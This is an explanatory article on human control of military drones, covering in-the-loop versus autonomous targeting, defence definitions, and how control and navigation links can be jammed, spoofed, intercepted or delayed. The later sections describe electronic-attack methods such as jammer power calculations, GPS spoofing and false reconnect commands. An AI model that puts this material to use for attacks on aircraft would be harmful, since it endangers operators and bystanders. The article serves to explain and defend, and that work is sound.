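# Human-in-the-Loop and Autonomous Control of Military Unmanned Aircraft

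## What remote control, programmed flight and independent action mean

A military unmanned aircraft flies without a person on board. Armed forces use such aircraft for surveillance, for attack and as targets in gunnery training. During the First World War, the US Army ordered 25 Kettering Bugs, small pilotless biplanes filled with explosive. The US Air Force worked on armed unmanned aircraft around the end of the Vietnam War, gave up in the late 1970s, and returned to them in the 1990s. Clark (2000), a US Air Force bomber pilot, recounted this history in *Uninhabited Combat Aerial Vehicles* to find out what had stopped the earlier projects and whether it would stop the next one.

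An aircraft without a pilot on board can be controlled in three ways. A remotely piloted aircraft has a distant person who steers or directs it during flight. That person needs a control link, the channel that carries commands to the aircraft and sends video and status data back. A programmed aircraft follows a route and rules that people set before launch. An independent aircraft uses its sensor data to choose its own actions in flight, possibly including its targets. Clark's definition of an unmanned aircraft excludes weapons that do not return, but that distinction matters little for control, because a drone that dives into a tank needs steering and a choice of target as much as one that drops a bomb and flies home.

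Another pair of terms concerns only the attack. Under human-in-the-loop control, the aircraft attacks only if a person acts, whereas under human-on-the-loop control, it attacks by itself unless the person watching stops it. Older texts say "man in the loop", often more loosely. Clark used it to mean some level of human involvement in decisions at various points of the mission, which would cover an operator who only changes the route.

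In-the-loop control ends between levels 5 and 6 of a ten-level scale by the engineer Thomas Sheridan, which Marra and McNeil reproduce in *Understanding “the Loop”*, a 2013 law-review article. At level 5, the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves. At level 6, the human has a limited time to veto the suggestion before the computer carries it out. How useful the veto is depends on the time allowed, but the scale doesn't specify a time, so two seconds and ten minutes both count as level 6.

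Under the US Department of Defense's policy directive *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), a weapon is autonomous if it can choose and attack targets by itself after someone has switched it on. An operator-supervised system is an autonomous one whose operator can step in and end an engagement. A semi-autonomous system is meant to engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (July 2026) roughly equates semi-autonomous with in-the-loop and operator-supervised with on-the-loop. The match is inexact because a fire-and-forget missile can be semi-autonomous even though nobody can influence it after launch.

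People often mistake these categories for prohibitions. In February 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, who worked on the Pentagon's counter-drone requirements, said that existing policy required the military to keep a human within the decision cycle. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the 2023 revision, says he was simply wrong. The definitions are under review again. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days.

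### Control by function

The "loop" in these phrases comes from John Boyd, a US Air Force pilot and strategist who described decision-making as a cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. Marra and McNeil stress that a machine can manage one stage alone and depend on a person at the next. For an armed aircraft, it is more practical to divide the work into five functions: flying (keeping the aircraft stable and at the right height and speed), navigating (knowing where it is and getting it where it should go), finding a target, deciding to attack it, and releasing the weapon. Each function can be done by remote control, a program or onboard judgement, independently of the others.

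Real aircraft combine these types of control. By 2013, the Global Hawk, a high-altitude US reconnaissance aircraft, could take off and land after an operator's click, but it could not point its camera at objects of interest on its own. The Predator and the Reaper, the best-known armed US types of those years, each had three flight modes: manual, semi-autonomous under an operator's supervision, and pre-programmed. An operator might let the program fly the Reaper to its station and take over there, so the term "remotely piloted" described its flight only part of the time. In every mode, a person decided whether to fire.

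The US Air Force draws the same division in a current project, the Collaborative Combat Aircraft, an unmanned jet meant to fly alongside crewed fighters. The service's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* (2026) states that the aircraft will not employ weapons autonomously and that only a human operator decides on each release. This commitment covers only weapons release, so the aircraft could still do nearly all of its own flying.

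Software running outside the aircraft may do some of the work of choosing targets. CSIS argues that software which merges sensor feeds and selects targets should count as a weapon system in its own right, wherever it runs. If such software gives an operator a target and the operator presses the button, the control is human-in-the-loop by definition, but how much of the choice the operator made is open to question.

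### Clark's spectrum and StrikeStar 2025

Clark wrote in 2000 that the more autonomous a system is, the less command and control it requires, partly because it can send less data. An aircraft that needs no approval to attack does not have to send a picture of its target, which takes up much more of a radio channel than coordinates or text. No data link at the time could carry live video from several aircraft at once.

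At the fully autonomous end of Clark's spectrum, the aircraft follows programmed waypoints to the target area, switches on its automatic target recognition (software that matches sensor data to known types of target) and attacks any target it recognises. At the opposite end, the aircraft flies to the area, detects a target and sends the image to the control station. It releases its weapon only after an operator verifies the target and sends back an authorisation.

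At both ends of Clark's spectrum, the aircraft flies itself to the area and detects the target with its own equipment. The spectrum covers only choosing the target and releasing the weapon, and no point on it involves a person flying the aircraft with a joystick.

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research arm, envisioned five people running 16 aircraft, with four operators controlling four each under a mission commander. At the time, a single Predator mission took as many as six people. The most ambitious ratio under discussion, six aircraft per person, would have been a 36-fold change, which Clark took as a sign of how much technology was still missing. Nobody can hand-fly four aircraft at once, so the operator's job had to shrink to monitoring the aircraft, changing the mission when necessary, and authorising the use of weapons.

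StrikeStar 2025, a concept that Clark traces to the Air Force's doctrine college in Alabama in 1996, combined both ends of the spectrum in one aircraft. It was to have a combat radius of 8,000 miles and stay over an area for up to several days. It would taxi, take off and climb by itself, then follow its programmed route unless it received new instructions. Its behaviour over the target area would depend on the mode planners had programmed. In the command-directed mode, it would enter a preset orbit and wait for targeting instructions from a control centre. In the autonomous mode, it would release weapons by itself, either against a target planners had assigned or against targets its sensors detected inside a "kill box", an area planners had marked out for it to search.

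The word "autonomous" therefore covered two different arrangements. StrikeStar would have been a programmed aircraft from take-off to landing if people had assigned its target beforehand. In a kill box, it would have been an independent aircraft, because people would have chosen only the area and left the software to select targets. In either case, controllers could still have ordered it home while the communications link held, which is a weak form of human-on-the-loop control.

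### Automation and autonomy

Marra and McNeil distinguish automation from autonomy, which StrikeStar's designers conflated. They define an automated machine as one that replaces a routine manual task with a fixed sequence of steps. An autonomous machine has three traits to a high degree: it seldom needs an operator (independence), it keeps working in surroundings that nobody prepared it for (adaptability), and it can change its plan to complete its mission without an operator's approval (discretion). All three traits come in degrees, and Marra and McNeil see no sharp boundary between automation and autonomy.

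In their example, a robot must travel a mile down a road and meets a boulder halfway. If its programmers told it to turn left at an obstacle, advance five feet and turn right, it may well get past without help, but only because they foresaw boulders of about that size. A more adaptable robot could recognise the obstacle and work out its own path. More discretion lets a robot take more risk. Suppose the robot normally considers only actions with a 90 per cent chance of success, and the only way forward is a jump with an 80 per cent chance. A robot with little discretion stops and calls for help, while one with a lot lowers its threshold and jumps.

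On this account, a machine that works without an operator is not necessarily autonomous. Clark called cruise missiles fully autonomous, but Marra and McNeil place the Tomahawk, the US Navy's long-range cruise missile, near the bottom of an eleven-level Air Force scale. On that scale, level 0 is a remotely piloted vehicle, level 1 executes a preplanned mission and level 10 is fully autonomous. The Tomahawk they describe could fly only over terrain that people had already mapped for it and could not take a new target in flight. The classifications differ because Clark considered how much the missile needs a person, while Marra and McNeil also consider how it performs when its surroundings no longer match the map.

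The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, had already objected in 2012 that people in the field said "autonomy" when they meant automated operation, according to a 2014 article in Air & Space Forces Magazine. The board considered all US military unmanned systems of that time to be remotely operated and said they used true automation only briefly, for instance when the link failed.

The Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon does not follow this distinction, because it depends on whether the weapon can select and engage targets alone, however crude the method. Israel's Harpy, a drone that could detect, attack and destroy radar transmitters from the early 1990s, arguably qualifies, according to Just Security. Yet a weapon that homes in on radar signals may have very little of what Marra and McNeil mean by adaptability. This combination is probably more worrying than either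 label suggests, because such a weapon can select a target on its own but has hardly any means of detecting a wrong choice.

### Four hard cases

A single label poorly describes the weapons people argue about most. The table shows who or what performs each function in four of them.

| | Flying | Navigating | Finding the target | Choosing the target | Releasing or detonating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
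| Cruise missile with a preset target | Program | Program | People, before launch | People, before launch | Program |
| Drone on a fibre-optic cable | Person | Person | Person | Person | Person |
| Drone with target lock | Person, then software | Person, then software | Person | Person | Person or software |
| Aircraft searching a marked area | Program or software | Program or software | Software | Software, unless a person must approve | Software, unless a person must approve |

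A cruise missile is a programmed aircraft whose target a person chooses, possibly hours before the missile arrives. After launch, no one is in the loop or on the loop. The missile still seems to count as semi-autonomous under the 2023 definition because an operator selected the target.

A fibre-optic drone is remotely piloted throughout its flight, though it can be mistaken for an independent one because it keeps working under radio jamming. A cable replaces the radio link, and a person still watches the video, steers and picks the target. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012), since superseded, did not apply to munitions that an operator guides by hand, and it gave wire-guided munitions as an example.

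Target lock is software that keeps steering the aircraft towards an object an operator has marked, even after the link is lost. The 2023 directive classes such homing as semi-autonomous, provided that an operator decides what to attack. With early versions of the Switchblade 600, a US attack drone, operators did most of the piloting and handed control to target lock for the final dive. In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's strike on Russian airfields in June 2025, operators selected the final target groups on their screens, and the drones could adjust their paths and detonate on impact after losing the signal. The control is human-in-the-loop because a person acted before the attack. But for the last seconds after the link is lost, the drone resembles a very short-range cruise missile with a moving target, and the person can no longer reverse the decision.

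An aircraft that searches a marked area performs the most important functions independently. LOCAAS, a small American munition designed in Clark's day, was meant to search about 50 square kilometres with a laser-radar seeker and attack what it identified. Each was to cost $33,000. People would choose the search area and the kinds of target beforehand, but the Pentagon does not count that as selecting a target. Under the directive, a particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a "specific target group" but a model of tank does not, so a weapon that may attack any tank of a given model within its search area is an autonomous weapon.

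Just Security gives an example of how easily a mission can cross that line. A brigade sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation that scouts spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. If the swarm then searches for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation, it isn't clear that the commander's original choice still covers them.

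Orders can also put an area-searching aircraft under closer human control than its technology requires. Anduril, a US defence company, markets its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop, and the drone can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself. In a 2023 interview, the company's chief executive said that an operator still makes the final call on each target, which is in-the-loop control. An outsider could not tell which rule applied by examining the aircraft. There is similar uncertainty about the Turkish Kargu-2, which forces in Libya used against retreating opponents. Some analysts concluded from a 2021 United Nations report that the drone had chosen its own targets, but the manufacturer disputes this.

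All of these designs address the same problem at different points of the mission. A control link lets a person respond to a surprise, such as an ambulance pulling up beside the target, but an enemy can cut the link. Clark pointed out that if an unmanned aircraft is waiting for approval and the operator cannot identify the target through its sensors, the operator cannot authorise the weapon, and the crewed aircraft that rely on the unmanned aircraft to suppress air defences fly on without that protection. Onboard instructions still work if the link is cut, but they were written before the ambulance arrived and may not cover it.

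## How the control link can be jammed, deceived, intercepted or delayed

A control link consists of an uplink, which carries commands to the aircraft, and a downlink, which returns video and status data. Both usually travel by radio, so anyone within range with the right equipment can intercept, jam or imitate them. In *RPVs, Data Links, and the Jamming Threat*, a paper for the American research institute RAND, Ellis (1977) called the link a new weak point, quite different in character from those that planners of air attacks had faced before.

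### The path of a command

The Reaper uses a direct radio link and a satellite link on the same flight. The U.S. Air Force fact sheet *MQ-9 Reaper* (January 2025) describes one crew near the runway that handles take-off and landing, and another in the continental United States that flies the rest of the mission by satellite.

When the pilot near the runway moves the stick, the ground station turns the movement into data and transmits it. A receiver on the aircraft decodes the command and passes it to the relevant system, such as the engine, the control surfaces or the camera. Sensors record the result, and the downlink carries it to the pilot's screen, where it guides the pilot's next movement. This direct link works only while nothing solid stands between the two antennas. CorpWatch's *Drone, Inc* puts its reach at about 170 miles (270 km).

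Beyond that, the command takes a longer path, which Thirtyacre's *Remotely Piloted Aircraft C2 Latency during Air-to-Air Combat* traces from the control station through ground networks, up to a satellite and down to the aircraft. Video and flight data come back the same way. Besides its surveillance video, the aircraft transmits pictures from its nose camera, which the pilot needs for flying, and readings such as location, direction and wind speed.

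Each part of this chain fails differently.

| Part lost | What the operator loses | What the aircraft can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Uplink | Steering, changes of plan, authorisation to fire | Send video and follow stored instructions |
| Downlink | Sight of the target and of the aircraft's condition | Receive commands that the operator gives blind |
| Direct radio link at the airfield | Hand-flown take-off and landing | Continue a flight under satellite control |
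| Satellite, or the ground network leading to it | Both directions at once, beyond line of sight | Follow stored instructions, or accept control from a station within direct range |
| Satellite navigation | A reliable position for the aircraft | Obey an operator who can steer by landmarks |

Under human-in-the-loop control, a strike needs both the downlink, which shows the operator the target, and the uplink, which carries the authorisation to the aircraft. *Data Links Functions, Attributes and Latency*, a textbook chapter from K-State Libraries, calls jamming a concern for the uplink alone, though it goes on to describe how a jammed downlink affects the operator. It argues that a preprogrammed flight can succeed without commands. That is true of a mission planned entirely in advance, but not of an aircraft that waits for permission to fire, because the operator can't approve a target without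 seeing it.

An enemy could disrupt an attack by jamming the link for a few seconds, or possibly even milliseconds, just as the operator aims and releases the weapon. Dougherty, Hill and Moore (2002) make this point in *Modeling Signal Latency Effects Using Arena*, a simulation study by US Air Force officers and an Air Force Institute of Technology professor. They cite no test for the milliseconds, but a few seconds is plausible because a vehicle can turn a corner in that time.

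The uplink also exposes the operators to attack, because direction-finding equipment can locate a ground station when it transmits, and some missiles home in on radio transmitters. K-State Libraries therefore recommends placing the antenna well away from the station and transmitting only when there is a command to send.

### How much stronger the jammer's signal arrives

Jamming means transmitting interference so that a receiver cannot recover the intended signal. How well it works depends largely on how strong each signal is when it reaches the receiver. A radio signal's strength falls in proportion to the square of the distance it has travelled, so doubling the distance leaves a quarter of the strength (Allman, Glover and Sanchez, 1999, *Enhancing TCP Over Satellite Channels using Standard Mechanisms*).

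If the operator and the jammer have equal antennas, and nothing blocks or reflects either signal, the comparison at the aircraft is simple:

jammer-to-signal ratio = (jammer power / operator power) × (operator distance / jammer distance)²

If the operator transmits with 1 watt from 10 km away and a 10-watt jammer is 2 km from the aircraft, the interference arrives 250 times stronger than the command. The jammer's greater power contributes a factor of 10, and its closer position contributes a larger factor of 5², or 25.

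This favours a target's defenders, because the aircraft has to fly away from its operator and towards them. In the table, the same transmitters are 12 km apart and the aircraft moves along the straight line between them.

| Distance from operator | Distance from jammer | Jammer-to-signal ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 3 km | 9 km | 1.1 |
| 6 km | 6 km | 10 |
| 10 km | 2 km | 250 |
| 11 km | 1 km | 1,210 |

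The two signals are equally strong when the aircraft is about 2.9 km from the operator. Beyond that, the jammer's signal is stronger, and its advantage grows as the aircraft approaches the target, where the operator most needs to look and decide. To match the jammer's signal at the 10 km point by power alone, the operator would need to transmit at 250 watts, which would make them much easier to locate.

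The downlink is harder to jam in this example because its receiver is on the ground beside the operator, 12 km from the jammer. If the aircraft is at the 10 km point and also transmits with 1 watt, the jamming signal at that receiver is 10 × (10/12)², or about 7, times as strong as the video, compared with 250 times as strong as the commands at the aircraft. Hills and buildings would probably weaken the jamming further, since both the jammer and the operator's antenna are near the ground.

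A link can still work at a ratio above 1. Engineers call the amount of interference it can withstand its anti-jam margin and measure it in decibels, a logarithmic scale on which 250 times is about 24. A link with a margin of 30 decibels would withstand the jammer in the example, and techniques such as frequency hopping can raise the margin.

Terrain can overturn the calculation by blocking most of the jammer's interference or by blocking the operator's commands. Small attack drones often lose the operator's signal as they dive, because trees or rising ground come between them and the operator, while a jammer beside the target still has a clear path to them.

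Directional antennas change the ratio because they concentrate transmission or reception in one direction. If the aircraft's antenna is 100 times more sensitive towards the operator than towards the jammer, the ratio of 250 falls to 2.5. If the jammer's crew then use an antenna that makes their signal ten times stronger at the aircraft, the ratio rises to 25. The crew must keep their antenna pointed at the moving aircraft, and the aircraft must keep its own pointed at the operator.

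### Satellite navigation as a second radio dependence

Most military drones use satellite navigation, such as the American Global Positioning System (GPS), and can lose their way without it even when the control link works. The satellites broadcast precisely timed radio signals, and a receiver on the aircraft calculates its position and speed from the arrival times of signals from several satellites. The aircraft doesn't transmit anything to the satellites. Many programmed aircraft that need no operator after launch still depend on these radio signals to follow their route.

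GPS signals are very weak by the time they reach the aircraft. The satellites orbit about 20,000 km up. A jammer 20 km from the aircraft is a thousand times closer, so with equal antennas and equal power, its signal arrives a million times stronger. The satellites' antennas concentrate their signals on the Earth, but this makes up only a small part of the difference. The Christian Science Monitor's *Iran hijacked US drone, says Iranian engineer* quotes Andrew Dempster, an Australian specialist in satellite navigation, who told a 2011 conference that even badly controlled signals from television towers and laptops could override GPS.

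If an aircraft loses satellite navigation, a pilot with working video can steer by roads and rivers, at least in daylight and clear weather, but a programmed aircraft needs another source of position. Many carry an inertial navigation system, which starts from a known point and adds up every acceleration and turn. Jamming can't affect these measurements, but small errors accumulate, so the estimated position drifts further from the true one the longer the flight lasts.

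The Kyiv Independent's *Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained*, which draws on reporting from October 2026, describes another substitute for satellite navigation. Ukrainian military intelligence found a system called Susanin on a recent version of the Geran-4, a Russian long-range attack drone. Susanin compares camera images of the ground with reference images stored on the drone. Other Russian drones have modules called Kometa, which make their satellite navigation harder to jam. Russia's development of these systems strongly suggests that jamming navigation works against drones that fly a stored route.

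### Jamming and false commands in Ukraine

The Kyiv Independent's main source is an officer of Ukraine's 112th Separate Territorial Defense Brigade, call sign Secret. One of his unit's antennas near the Belarusian border disrupts the navigation of drones heading for Kyiv. His teams also work close to the front line in the east.

Secret explains jamming by comparing the signal between a drone and its operator to a song from a loudspeaker. The crudest way to interfere with the song is to play something else through a much bigger loudspeaker, which corresponds to raw power in the ratio above, but a listener may still pick out the words. If the song is a fast rap, a better method is to play another rapper at the same speed, so that the listener can't separate the two voices. Interference that resembles the real signal can therefore disrupt the link more than its power alone would suggest.

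Depending on their programming, some drones fly on when they lose the signal, and others return to the last place where reception was good. Secret's unit has learned to exploit this return. Jamming can also be effective without bringing drones down. Secret showed the newspaper a map on which Russian drones' flight paths bend away from his position after the system arrived. A longer route uses more fuel or battery, which reduces how far the drones can reach.

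Spoofing means sending a signal, sometimes a very short one, that the receiver accepts as genuine. For a time, Secret's unit transmitted a command that told Russian drones to reconnect to their operator. A drone that accepted the command dropped its connection to the real operator, failed to find a new one, and fell to the ground. One accepted message broke the link, whereas a jammer has to keep transmitting to hold a link down. The unit needed to know the command and how to make it look authentic, but it did not have to fly the drone or take over its camera.

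That knowledge can go out of date quickly. Secret says his unit sometimes loses the ability, overnight, to bring down a particular drone because Russian engineers have changed its software or hardware. Operators on both sides have also moved their video to higher frequencies, including some that his equipment cannot detect. Replacing the equipment is slow. He once waited ten or eleven months for 12 units of a device when he needed about 150.

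All of this is one unit's account of its own successes, and the newspaper doesn't say how many drones were lost to false commands. The method is plausible, though, because a receiver that doesn't check where a command comes from would accept a well-made copy. K-State Libraries recommends that the sender attach secret authentication codes to commands for the aircraft to verify. A drone with this check would reject the false reconnect command, but jamming could still cut its control link.

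### The University of Texas navigation test

An attacker can send an aircraft false navigation signals without interfering with its control link. A team from the University of Texas demonstrated this on 19 June 2012 at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico, at the invitation of the US Department of Homeland Security. Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys describe their demonstration in *Drone Hack* (2012).

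They targeted the university's own Hornet Mini, an unmodified unmanned helicopter about five feet long. Its software combined readings from a GPS receiver, an altimeter, a magnetometer and motion sensors into a single estimate of position. The team ordered it to hover about 60 feet above the ground. Their transmitter, on a hilltop 620 metres away, imitated the civilian GPS signals so closely that the drone's receiver switched from the real signals to the false ones without interruption.

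The team then altered the false signals so that the GPS receiver reported movement that wasn't happening, and the autopilot corrected by flying in the opposite direction. In some runs, the receiver reported that the drone was rising, and the autopilot pushed it down towards the ground. The drone relied on its altimeter for height, but the attack still worked because the software also used the vertical speed from GPS to predict its height. A safety pilot stood by to keep the drone from drifting out of control.

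In this case the receiver kept reporting a normal position, so the autopilot had no sign that anything was wrong, as it would have had if the signal had been lost. The drone responded to the false data as designed. An autopilot that held its position more accurately would have followed the false data more closely.

The test conditions favoured the attacker, since the drone hovered at a known spot, the range was short, and the drone used unencrypted civilian signals. Shepard and colleagues claim only short-term control. Whoever deceives the autopilot has to take over its job, which requires knowing the drone's true position to within metres at every moment, its intended destination, and how the autopilot will react. They write that fine control of a drone is difficult to achieve this way, though making it crash is not.

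Reports of the test slightly exaggerated it. Marine Corps Times' *School ‘Spoofs’ Drone, Warns of Hijackings* (2012) gave the range as about a kilometre, citing a university news release, and put the cost of the device at under $1,000. The labour to build one would cost more than the parts. Shepard and colleagues estimated that more than 100 university researchers worldwide knew enough to build a comparable device from scratch with a year of dedicated work. They were more worried about cheap commercial signal simulators, which can't take over a drone as smoothly but can confuse a civilian drone's navigation enough to disrupt its flight.

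### The Predator video intercepted in Iraq

An enemy can also watch a drone's video without disrupting the aircraft or its link. In December 2008, US forces captured a Shiite militant in Iraq whose laptop contained video from American drones, and they found more on other militants' laptops in July 2009. IEEE Spectrum's *Iraqi Militants Tap Into UAV Video Feeds Using $25.95 COTS Software*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the Predator sent some of its video unencrypted and that the militants intercepted it with programs such as SkyGrabber, a Russian product for picking up films and music from satellite broadcasts.

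Dale Meyerrose, a former chief information officer of the US intelligence community who helped field the drones in the 1990s, disagreed with news reports that called the interception hacking. In Lawrence Journal-World's *Insurgents intercepted drone spy video feeds*, he compared it to criminals listening to a police scanner. Officials found no evidence that the militants had taken control of a drone or jammed one. But the militants did learn which roads and buildings the Americans were watching, and people who know a camera is on them can hide or stop what they are doing.

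The Pentagon had known about the gap since the 1990s. According to the Journal, the Predator's manufacturer used its own communications technology, which didn't work with widely used encryption systems, and adding encryption would have raised the price and delayed deployment. Officials also assumed that local adversaries wouldn't know how to exploit the gap. By 2009, fixing it meant upgrading at least 600 aircraft and thousands of ground stations.

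De Luce (2009), in *Pentagon plays down security breach with US drones*, reports that members of the Joint Chiefs of Staff discussed the missing encryption in 2004 and 2005, with Russia and China in mind. Some officers feared that an enemy might intercept the video, alter it and feed it to commanders in the field. Senior members of the Joint Staff dismissed the concern, and nobody has reported such an attack. But it would be the most damaging attack on human-in-the-loop control, because the link would appear to work while the operator relied on a false picture.

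### The RQ-170 lost to Iran

In late 2011, Iran captured an RQ-170 Sentinel, a secret American stealth reconnaissance drone, and showed it almost undamaged on television. The case is weak evidence that an enemy can take over a military aircraft by deceiving its navigation, although people often cite it as proof.

The Christian Science Monitor published the Iranian version, which came from an unnamed engineer who said he was working on the captured aircraft. He said Iranian specialists jammed the control link, which put the drone on autopilot. They then fed it false GPS signals, so that it landed in Iran while its navigation system placed it at its home base in Afghanistan. According to the engineer, the two sites were at nearly the same altitude, and a difference of a few metres caused the damage to the drone's underside, which Iran had covered with banners. A former US Navy electronic warfare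 specialist told the newspaper that redirecting a drone through its GPS was possible but not easy.

American officials gave other explanations. Government Executive's *Officials* (2011) reports that they lost contact with the drone on 29 November and thought a navigation failure had probably caused the crash. They said there was no evidence of hacking, but the article notes that it was unclear how they would know. General Norton Schwartz, then the Air Force's chief of staff, later said that Iran had nothing to do with the loss. SecurityWeek's *Air Force Says Iran Didn’t Down Captured Drone* adds that the Air Force had investigated a combination of pilot error and technical malfunction but would not release the cause.

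There are technical reasons to doubt the engineer's account. Shepard and colleagues, who had good reason to find navigation spoofing credible, called the Iranian claims "highly questionable". The drone should have been using encrypted military GPS signals, which are extremely hard to imitate. They mention that some experts had suggested Iran could have jammed the military signals and faked the civilian ones, if the drone was programmed to fall back on civilian signals when it lost the military ones. Nobody outside the programme has shown that it was set up that way.

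The Aviationist's *Infographic* (2011) raises a separate objection to the engineer's story, which depends on the drone landing itself at its home base after losing contact. The RQ-170's lost-link routine, the actions it takes when contact with the operator ends, did not include such a landing. Some aeronautical engineers have also pointed out that the aircraft steered mainly by inertial navigation, which false GPS signals would not control directly. The attackers would also have had to track a stealth aircraft precisely enough to guide it down, which is much harder than the Texas team's task with a small helicopter hovering in plain view.

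The American account is also incomplete, because officials could not explain at the time how an aircraft that had malfunctioned reached the ground nearly whole. Both governments had an interest in their own version. A malfunction seems more likely on the published evidence, perhaps with jamming as a contributing cause, but neither side has released data that would settle the question. K-State Libraries' chapter lists the capture as a case of GPS spoofing but later says it is unclear whether Iran used jamming or deception.

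### Delay through a satellite

Even a control link that is working perfectly delays signals. Many communications satellites are in geostationary orbit, about 36,000 km above the equator, where they circle the Earth once a day and so stay over the same spot. At the speed of light, roughly 300,000 km per second, a radio signal takes 0.24 seconds to travel up to a satellite directly overhead and back down. Allman and colleagues give 0.28 seconds for stations at the edge of the satellite's view.

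An operator who moves the stick has to wait for the command to reach the aircraft and for the video showing its effect to come back. The video is always slightly out of date, so the aircraft is no longer where the operator sees it. The two trips through the satellite take between 0.48 and 0.56 seconds, during which an aircraft flying at 80 metres per second (288 km/h) covers between 38 and 45 metres.

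This is the minimum that physics allows. Compressing the video, encrypting it and passing it through ground networks add further delay, and people who have worked with these aircraft disagree widely about how much. Thirtyacre gives 0.25 to 1.0 seconds in each direction, or 0.5 to 2 seconds for the full loop, during which the aircraft flies 40 to 160 metres. SatNews (2009) reported a 2-second delay for the Reaper. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *A Division of Labor*, a Predator squadron commander spoke of 6 seconds. K-State Libraries quotes James Poss, a retired Air Force general, who put the delay at 5 to 8 seconds and attributed it to encryption as well as distance. In 8 seconds, the aircraft would fly 640 metres. None of these sources explains how the delay was measured, and the equipment differed between years, so the lower range seems the safer basis for calculation. Even within that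 range, processing can add more delay than distance does.

Delay affects landing most, because a pilot near the ground makes many small corrections and has little room for error. If a correction arrives late, the pilot tends to add another before seeing the effect of the first, and the aircraft swings from side to side or up and down. Milliman, in *UAVs test crash in simulator during latency testing in latency testing*, describes a US Navy study in which engineers crashed hundreds of Pioneer and Predator drones in a flight simulator to find the delay at which operators lose control. The Air Force avoided the problem by stationing crews near the runway, where the direct link has almost no delay.

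Thirtyacre measured the effect of delay on air combat by having 29 experienced fighter pilots fly 12 simulated dogfights each, with total delays of up to 1.25 seconds. He scored their position near the end of each fight. A score of 1 meant that the pilot was directly behind the opponent, and −1 meant the reverse. In fights that began at high speed, the longest delay lowered the average score by about 0.4, which between evenly matched aircraft would turn an even fight into a probable defeat. Pilots rolled past the angle they wanted and, at delays of 0.75 seconds or more, had trouble controlling their speed. Thirtyacre warns against using the scores to predict who would win, because the pilots' simulated aircraft could outmanoeuvre the opponent's, which let them rescue some bad positions.

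In attacks on ground targets, the effect of a delay depends on the target's speed as well as the aircraft's. Dougherty and colleagues simulated an operator using a distant drone to point a laser at a moving vehicle to guide a bomb to it. The average miss grew in proportion to both the delay and the vehicle's speed. A vehicle moving at 50 feet per second (about 55 km/h) travels 25 feet in half a second and 100 feet in two seconds. With several seconds of delay, the simulated laser pointed hundreds of feet from the vehicle. The simulated operator always aimed where the vehicle appeared on the screen, but a real operator could aim ahead of it or let software on the aircraft track it.

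Delay harms the decision to attack much less than it harms steering. A person walking at 1.5 metres per second moves less than a metre in half a second, so a picture half a second old seldom misleads an operator about who or what is at the target. Delay is more harmful if somebody walks into view just after the operator has authorised the weapon, because a command to stop then arrives late by the sum of the picture's age, the operator's reaction time and the command's transmission time.

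Engineers have since reduced the problem of delay in two ways. The first is to use satellites in low orbit, which are much closer. By Allman and colleagues' figures, a signal through one takes between a few milliseconds and about 80 milliseconds. General Atomics' *Capability Provides Global Coverage That Enables Operations Anywhere in the World* (2023), a statement by the Reaper's manufacturer, reports a test flight with such a link in December 2022. The second is to automate the tasks that cannot tolerate delay. The Reaper can now take off and land automatically, and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *MQ-9 Pilots Learn To Take Off and Land Via Satellite* describes crews who flew entire missions by satellite, supervising the autopilot on the runway instead of steering.

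## Whether a control link can be defended in war

In the 1970s, many people believed that an enemy could jam control links cheaply and that protecting them would be expensive. This belief caused much of the reluctance to put remotely piloted aircraft into service, and Ellis thought it came from a bad method. Planners estimated the best jammer the Soviet Union might build and then specified a link that could withstand it. Anyone could defeat the specification on paper by imagining a stronger jammer, because nobody had asked what that jammer would cost. The method also gave planners no way to decide how much protection was worth buying.

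Ellis compared whole forces instead. He considered aircraft that would fly over Warsaw Pact ground forces, find tanks and guns, and mark them for strike aircraft. He proposed judging a link by its effect on the number of targets destroyed, or on the movement of the front line, given what each side had spent over the life of its equipment. By that measure, a link that fails on some flights can still be good enough.

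### What a jammer has to be worth

When the attacker introduces such aircraft, a defender with extra money to respond can buy either more guns and missiles or a jamming system. Jamming is the better choice only if it saves more targets than guns and missiles bought with the same money. Ellis therefore advised the attacker to make the link just resistant enough that jamming an aircraft costs the defender as much as shooting it down. Any further protection is wasted, because the defender would buy guns and missiles instead.

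The attacker can also beat jammers by sending more aircraft, which limits how much jam resistance is worth paying for. Ellis gave no figures, but an invented example shows the calculation. An attacker needs 100 drones to get through, at $20,000 each. If jamming stops a fifth of them, the attacker must launch 125, at an extra cost of $500,000. Protecting the links of the original 100 is cheaper only if it defeats the jamming for less than $5,000 per drone. If jamming stops half, the attacker must launch 200, and the limit rises to $20,000 per drone. A better jammer requires a better link but also justifies spending more on it, so Ellis could not say in general whether a better jammer would make the attacker's problem worse.

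Both sides usually have to choose without knowing what the other has bought. If the attacker puts all its money into jam resistance and the defender has bought guns, the attacker gains nothing. If the attacker buys extra aircraft to outnumber guns and the defender has bought jammers, more targets survive than the attacker planned. Ellis concluded that nobody could say in general whether a defender would rather jam or shoot, because the answer depends on current prices and technology.

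### Hiding a signal in a wide band

The main electronic defence against jamming is spread-spectrum transmission, which sends a signal over a much wider band of frequencies than its data needs. In one form, frequency hopping, the transmitter and receiver switch together between many channels in an order they compute from a shared secret key. A jammer without the key has to guess the channel or divide its power among all of them, and dividing it evenly among 100 channels puts only a hundredth of it on the one in use.

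In direct-sequence transmission, the sender multiplies each bit of data by a fast code that looks random, which spreads the signal across a wide band. The receiver multiplies everything that arrives by the same code. This returns the wanted signal to a narrow band and spreads the interference, so a filter can remove most of it.

Engineers call this benefit processing gain. It is roughly the width of the band used divided by the width the data alone would need, and it reduces the jammer's advantage by the same factor. In the earlier example, the jammer's signal reached the aircraft 250 times stronger than the operator's. A gain of 100 would leave it 2.5 times stronger, which would probably still break the link, while a gain of 1,000 would leave it a quarter as strong as the operator's.

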